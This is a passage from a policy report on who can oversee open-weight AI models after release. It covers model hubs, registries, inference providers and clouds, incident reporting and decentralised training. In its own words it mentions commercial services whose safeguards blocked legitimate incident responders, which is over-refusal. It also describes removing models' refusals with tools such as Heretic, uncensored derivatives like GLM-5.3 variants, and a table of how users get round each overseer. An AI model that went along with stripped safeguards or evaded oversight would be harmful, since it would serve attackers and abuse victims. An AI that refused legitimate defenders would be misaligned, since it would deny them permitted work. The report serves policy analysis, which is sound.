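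*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether anyone could carry out a ban on open-weight models at all. A ban by one government would probably not be enough. If China stopped all new releases, people could still download Amazon's Ergo, which scored close to Kimi K3.1 Pro on one coding test. A lasting limit would need at least the United States and China to agree. In September, according to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, but agreeing on which models to withhold would be much harder.

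Other countries have reason to distrust both the United States and China as suppliers. The June directive showed that Washington could cut off foreigners from an American service overnight, and the October draft showed that Beijing might withhold future Chinese weights. A second essay in Lawfare compares Chinese open models with the subsidised telephone equipment that China once supplied to Ethiopia. It took Ethiopia years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model keeps running without its maker's help, but a government that builds its services on Qwen still depends on others for the next version and for the chips to run it.

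## Oversight after release

Once weights are public, oversight depends on the companies that store models, run them for customers, rent out computers or carry internet traffic. Each can block or expose some misuse, but none can stop someone who already has the weights and a computer that can run them. They also act inconsistently. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found moderation on only 3% of the hosted tools it checked on Hugging Face. In October 2026 Hugging Face deleted one model made for cyberattacks but left similar ones online. Most arrangements for these companies to share what they know are voluntary or still proposals.

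### Who can still act

Seven kinds of company or group handle open-weight models after release, and some belong to more than one kind. Hugging Face, for example, stores files and runs small tools on its own servers.

| Party | What it sees | What it can do | What it must do | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Uploads, descriptions, download requests | Hide, gate or delete a repository; close an account | In the EU, handle reports of illegal content and explain removals | Another hub, a mirror, a file-sharing network |
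| Registry of compressed models | Which models people fetch | Drop a model or stop featuring it | Much the same as a hub | Fetch the file from a hub and compress it |
| Inference provider | Accounts, prompts and answers | Log, filter, slow down or ban | Obey general law; no US federal rule requires safeguards | Another provider with the same model, or their own hardware |
| Cloud company | Who pays, for which chips and for how long | Check customers; switch off a machine | Obey court orders and sanctions | Another cloud, or several small rentals |
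| Internet provider | The subscriber behind an address | Forward warnings; block connections | Obey court orders | An encrypted tunnel or another network |
| App or code platform | Published programs and their descriptions | Remove an app; put code behind a login | In the EU, much the same as a hub | Direct download |
| Maker of agent software | Often nothing after installation | Choose default settings; publish updates | Little, if the software is free and non-commercial | Change the code or keep an old version |

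Inference providers see the most of how a model is used, because every prompt passes through their servers. The maker of a free program for running models may see none of this, but its default settings apply to every user who doesn't change them. Ollama, for example, doesn't expose a model server to the internet by default.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear about models that have merely had their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards in July 2026. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber use. Another GLM-5.3 version without safeguards, from the same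 uploader, stayed on the site behind a page where users accept conditions. In the uploader's own tests, that model refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. A second account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative that it claimed to have tested at writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the first model.

The label seems to have made the difference. A rule about labels is easy to apply to three million models, but an uploader can comply by choosing a less provocative name. Judging models by their behaviour would make the rule harder to evade, but would also remove models that security testers use for legitimate work. People close to the technique for removing safeguards disagree about it. Philipp Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool that automates the technique, told Stokel-Walker that it simply makes a model answer. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who discovered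 the mechanism behind it, said he felt torn.

Deleting a model whose refusals have been removed has some effect, even though a determined attacker could make his own. Heretic reduced the work to a single command, according to 10a Labs, but modifying a very large model also requires a server that can load it. An attacker who finds a ready-made copy can skip the modification.

For models that its community flags as high risk, Hugging Face considers milder options than deletion, such as lowering their visibility in feeds, asking the owner to make them private, gating them or disabling access. Anyone can report a repository, but the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Outsiders can then follow how the site handles complaints, but the uploader is also alerted, other people can learn where the model is, and a victim of fake nude images has to complain in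 public. In the EU, people who disagree with a decision can take it to an independent dispute body, and Hugging Face promises to cooperate, according to a policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces.

GitHub uses a narrower test for code. It intervenes when someone uses the platform to deliver malware or exploits in an active attack, and it usually puts the content behind a login instead of deleting it. GitHub describes these restrictions as temporary where feasible and says they are not meant to purge copies. Evidence of an ongoing attack is a clearer standard than a guess about a file's purpose. This standard would rarely apply to model weights, though, because hub operators can see downloads but not any attacks that follow.

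Datasets may deserve more attention from hubs than they get. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that the specialised data needed to make a model dangerous is often harder to obtain than the model. If a hub hosts such data for free, restricting access to it might slow attackers more than deleting one of many similar models.

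### Tools that run on the hub's own servers

Hugging Face hosts tools called Spaces, which visitors can use in a web browser without downloading anything. AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces with a plain request to undress a woman in a photograph, and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

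The researchers also set up Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. Of every 1,000 requests, about 730 were sexual, and about 606 of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. About 49 involved a minor. These requests went to a few Spaces and may not be typical of the whole site, since people who want such images probably try one editing tool after another until one works. Even so, an operator of such a Space would have found requests like these if it had checked its own records.

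Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face two days after the audit appeared. She said the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but called it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform, and she asked whether it had ever tried to do so (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

Hugging Face's objection to a single filter is reasonable, because a Space can run almost any program and the filter would have to handle chess games, medical classifiers and image editors alike. But 3% of audited Spaces have some moderation, which shows that individual tools can be moderated. Hugging Face could require a content check on every public image editor and feature only the ones that have it. When it runs the tool, its position is close to that of an inference provider, and it can't use the usual excuse for open weights, that the files are out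 of reach.

The European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and to the AI Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). A European ban on "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the Commission. Stan reports the objection that the ban will not achieve its purpose if people can get the same result from a general image editor on a hub. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires many platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it does not cover the models that make them.

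Models removed from one site tend to reappear on another. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making fake images of particular people, mostly on Civitai, a hub for image models. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants targeted women, including Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users uploaded many of them again elsewhere, and a large batch ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's policy did not explicitly forbid models of someone's likeness. The site also hosted openly pornographic models that did break the policy, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

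The ban still had some effect. Payment companies used their influence over Civitai's income to get thousands of models removed that complaints had not. The copies became harder to find for people who knew only Civitai. But this kind of pressure works on one company at a time, and the next company gets no warning from it.

### Registries, repackagers and a cheap improvement

What a registry offers by default can matter more than what a hub deletes. Dolphin models, which lack the usual safeguards, power 30% of the applications in the 10a Labs census. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama's registry, where a programmer can add a Dolphin model with one command. If Ollama stopped listing these models, existing copies would remain, but programmers who choose whatever is easiest to add would choose something else.

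Repackagers also respond to requests. The busiest one in the census runs a public request page with about 3,000 discussions. A developer that wanted to spread a corrected version of its model could ask there, and a hub could monitor the page for early signs of demand. Neither Ollama nor the repackagers have any special duty to cooperate.

Hubs could help everyone else by checking where each upload came from. The UK AI Security Institute considers integration with distribution platforms, rather than technical limits, the main barrier to using provenance tools. Checking seems to need little computing power. The program by Bin Adil and Aamir takes about two minutes per model, so seven copies running around the clock could check 5,000 uploads a day. If hubs ran the check, they would label the hobbyist's version of Heron with Heron's name even if she hadn't tagged it, and a warning about Heron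 could reach the people who download hers. She could still avoid the check by disguising the weights or using a hub that doesn't run it.

### Companies that run models for others

An inference provider can filter what its customers do, but it can also sell unfiltered access. On 31 August 2026, a startup called Abliteration released a hosted model for offensive cyber work and other tasks that mainstream services refuse, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The company made the model by removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, whose weights had been released only days earlier. The company says the model still won't write sexual content about children or text encouraging self-harm.

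No rule stopped this. The US government had introduced voluntary pre-release safety checks for the main AI developers that August, but the checks did not cover open models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Removing refusals takes far less computing than the EU's one-third limit, so the change alone would not make Abliteration the provider of a new model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

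A hosted service at least has an address, a bank account and customer records. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from Dolphin's creator. 10a Labs found that other people had since repackaged that version in 73 repositories on Hugging Face. A court could close Venice.ai and obtain its logs, but the repackaged copies would remain.

Customers can also change providers within minutes, because many providers offer the same weights through nearly identical interfaces. Suppose ten companies host Heron, and each takes a week on average to notice a fraudster and ban him. By moving from one company to the next, he can work for ten weeks, but if the first company warns the others, he has little more than one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers share such warnings, and sharing them would be at least as useful among providers.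 But a shared warning can also lock an innocent customer out of every provider at once, so the scheme would need standards of evidence and a way to appeal.

### Checks on people who rent computers

Customer checks would require cloud companies to verify who rents large amounts of computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute lists "know your customer" checks among the tools for open-weight models, mainly as a way for developers to learn who their users are and grant access selectively.

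These checks suit training better than use. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month takes about 10,000 H100 chips, and few customers rent that many. Running Kimi K3 takes far fewer. At 4 bits its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so

1,400 / 80 = 17.5,

or at least 18 chips. Clouds usually rent such chips in servers of eight. Three servers at $2 per chip-hour cost $48 an hour. To catch a person who rents those servers for an attack, the checks would have to cover every university group and small company with a similar bill. A fraudster with a smaller model needs only one chip, or none if he owns a gaming card.

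Once someone gives them a reason, cloud providers can quickly switch off a machine, cancel its credentials or filter its traffic. None of this works for a server in someone's home, so SentinelLABS recommends ordinary cloud controls for the cloud-hosted part of the exposed network and "sanitation mechanisms" for the home servers.

The obvious way to deal with open model servers in homes is to notify their owners. A scanner would find an open server and send its address to the internet provider, which would look up the subscriber and explain how to close it. Similar notices already exist for exposed machines in general. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, sends free reports to network operators, and Britain's NCSC runs an early-warning service for organisations that sign up. Extending these notices to model servers would require no new law and no inspection of anyone's prompts, because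 the provider would learn only that a port is open, which anyone can already see. It would make sense to start with the 5,000 or so hosts that SentinelLABS found both capable and dependable, since those are the most useful to an attacker. Notices would protect careless owners but would not stop people who run closed servers for crime.

### Identifiers, logs and flaws

A website cannot rely on the name an agent gives to identify it, but a cryptographic signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes a public key and uses software to sign every request the agent sends with a matching secret key. The website then checks the signature against the public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way, but most products in the AI Agent Index had no published, stable identifier.

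Signatures identify the people behind well-behaved open-weight agents but not the others, because signing is voluntary. The stranger who built an agent on Heron can leave the signature out, and his agent will look like an ordinary browser. Websites could encourage honest operators to sign by giving signed agents better access. If websites refused all unsigned visitors, human visitors would also have to prove who they are.

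Activity records raise a similar problem. METR could reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI had kept transcripts. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but it doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. Makers of agent software could turn on local logging by default and let the owner decide whether to share the logs. A company that left logging on would then have records to examine after an accident, though a criminal would turn it off.

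Flaw disclosure is well established for ordinary software. A researcher tells the developer privately, the developer prepares a fix, and both publish once users can install it. This works for the programs that run models, such as Ollama and vLLM, and could also work for flaws in handling a common compression format. Publishing a weakness in the weights, however, helps attackers for as long as people keep running old copies. SentinelLABS calls for disclosure processes and a coordinated response to misuse, but these remain proposals for weights. The first step would be a contact list of the developer, the main repackagers and the largest inference providers for each popular model.

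### Incident reports and a public observatory

The EU already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. California's frontier law requires the developers it covers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Both laws put the duty on the developer. But the developer of an open-weight model may first hear of an incident from the news, and the inference provider, the cloud company and the victim often know more about it.

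Public databases also rely on the news. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), covers the AI Forensics audit. Software wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning not to report it as the OECD's official view. The entry covers an unknown number of images and victims, so the number of entries is a poor measure of harm.

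CFG wants cybersecurity and infrastructure agencies to track particular patterns, such as exploit code written by AI and model-assisted searches for flaws. It suggests the OECD's common reporting framework as a template, so that countries can combine their records. Combined records would also allow an estimate of what everyone has missed. Suppose police list 200 incidents in a year, hosting companies list 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The police then know of 30 out of the companies' 150, or a fifth. If they know of a fifth of all incidents too, the total is

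200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher than estimated. The lists would also have to describe incidents in enough detail to match them, and many entries currently don't name the model.

A public observatory would combine such incident records with catalogue data and test results. An entry for Heron could show its known derivatives and the evidence linking each one to Heron, its downloads, the tests run on each version, and the number of exposed servers offering it. Parts of this already exist. Longpre and colleagues publish a dataset and a live dashboard of downloads, Interconnects' Artifacts Hub lists adoption alongside benchmark scores, and government institutes publish tests of a few leading models. No public service yet appears to combine these with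 provenance checks and incident records.

The observatory would have to decide how much to publish and where to get its data. A ranked list of derivatives with dangerous abilities would also help attackers choose a model, so the observatory could publish totals and give the names to hubs and government testers first. The source of the data matters because in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia also publishes its own models, so it would control the best record of how people use its competitors' models. Regular public releases of anonymised download data would make the observatory less dependent on that promise.

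Government institutes already share some of the testing, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. They have no similar arrangement for derivative models, where dividing the work would save the most effort.

### When no company runs the system

A network that trains or runs a model on many owners' machines may have no operator to regulate. A law could instead put duties on those who coordinate the network, own its machines or pay for it. The EU's rules go only as far as usually treating the coordinator of a joint project as the model's provider.

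Coordinators are the easiest to reach, and every large run so far has had one. They could be required to keep a list of participants, retain saved versions of the model for testing and be able to stop the run. This would also discourage designs like the one Pluralis is working towards, in which nobody can stop the run.

Duties on machine owners would be much less effective. Suppose a network splits a model into seven stages, like the Pluralis run, with 20 machines for each stage. It stops only when some stage has no machine left. If the authorities disconnect each machine with probability q, the chance that every stage survives is

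(1 − q²⁰)⁷.

The network would almost certainly continue if half of its machines were lost, and would have a 40% chance of continuing if 90% were. New volunteers can also replace the lost machines, and most owners will be outside any one country. It would be unfair to hold a volunteer responsible for a model when their computer holds only a seventh of it and they cannot read what passes through. A duty to disconnect after an official notice would be easier to defend than liability for whatever the network does.

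Payment may be the better target, as it was with Civitai. Bittensor paid the Covenant-72B participants in its own currency, and in many countries the exchanges that convert such currencies into dollars already check their customers. A network of unpaid enthusiasts would not be subject to this pressure, but would struggle to assemble enough computing power for a large model.

### What closer watching would cost

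More oversight of intermediaries leads more companies to keep records of what people do with AI. An inference provider that logs prompts to catch fraudsters also collects medical questions and business secrets, which thieves and governments may want. The EU forbids its member states to impose a general duty on hosts and internet providers to monitor everything they handle. This allows rules triggered by a specific complaint, an exposed port or a very large rental, but not a requirement to scan every prompt, which would also push careful users towards private computers, where nobody could monitor or help them.

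Compliance costs would burden small firms most. A large cloud company can hire staff to check identities and answer regulators, but a two-person hosting business or a volunteer project may close. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* lists separate contact points for authorities and for users, which is little trouble for a company of Mistral's size. Duties could grow with the number of users, as several already do under that Act, but a small service with dangerous customers would then have the lightest duties.

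Users can also turn to sites abroad. If Hugging Face deleted every model without safeguards, ModelScope or a file-sharing network could host them, and Western researchers would lose their best way to observe them. The 10a Labs census was possible because the uploaders worked in public. This doesn't justify leaving every model up, because a hub could delete the worst ones and keep their records available to researchers. But policymakers should count how many users stop using the models and how many only move elsewhere, which nobody has measured for model takedowns.

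### Using the capability lag for defence

During the lag between closed and open models, defenders can use the closed ones to find and repair weaknesses. If defenders repair a share r of the vulnerable systems each month, the share still vulnerable after L months is

(1 − r)ᴸ.

At a repair rate of 20% a month, 41% of the systems are still vulnerable after four months and 17% after eight. Doubling the lag would help a great deal, but raising the repair rate to 36% a month would reach the same 17% in four months. Governments have little control over when a foreign developer publishes its weights, but they have more control over how quickly their own hospitals and water companies install updates.

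CFG argues that European funding goes mostly to computing and model training, with little for this kind of preparation. It proposes security assessments for operators of critical infrastructure, with subsidised access to approved tools, and support for smaller businesses, which often lack the money and expertise to defend themselves. In Europe, 17% of small and medium-sized firms use AI, against 55% of larger enterprises. The NCSC found that standard security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. This supports spending first on basic measures, such as updates and stronger logins, which work whether attackers use open models, closed models or no model.

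Some defenders will need open models themselves. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, it first tried leading models through commercial services, without success. Analysts had to submit large amounts of real attack material, and the services' safeguards apparently could not tell them from attackers. Boudier advises companies to set up an open model on their own machines before they need it. He works for Hugging Face, which benefits from that advice, but a hospital responding to a break-in has reason to keep its files away from outside services. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

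The example supports access for defenders more than it supports open release in general. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing filters for those teams. Anthropic did something similar when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. But small organisations seldom get this kind of access in advance, and an attack may be over before a provider approves them.
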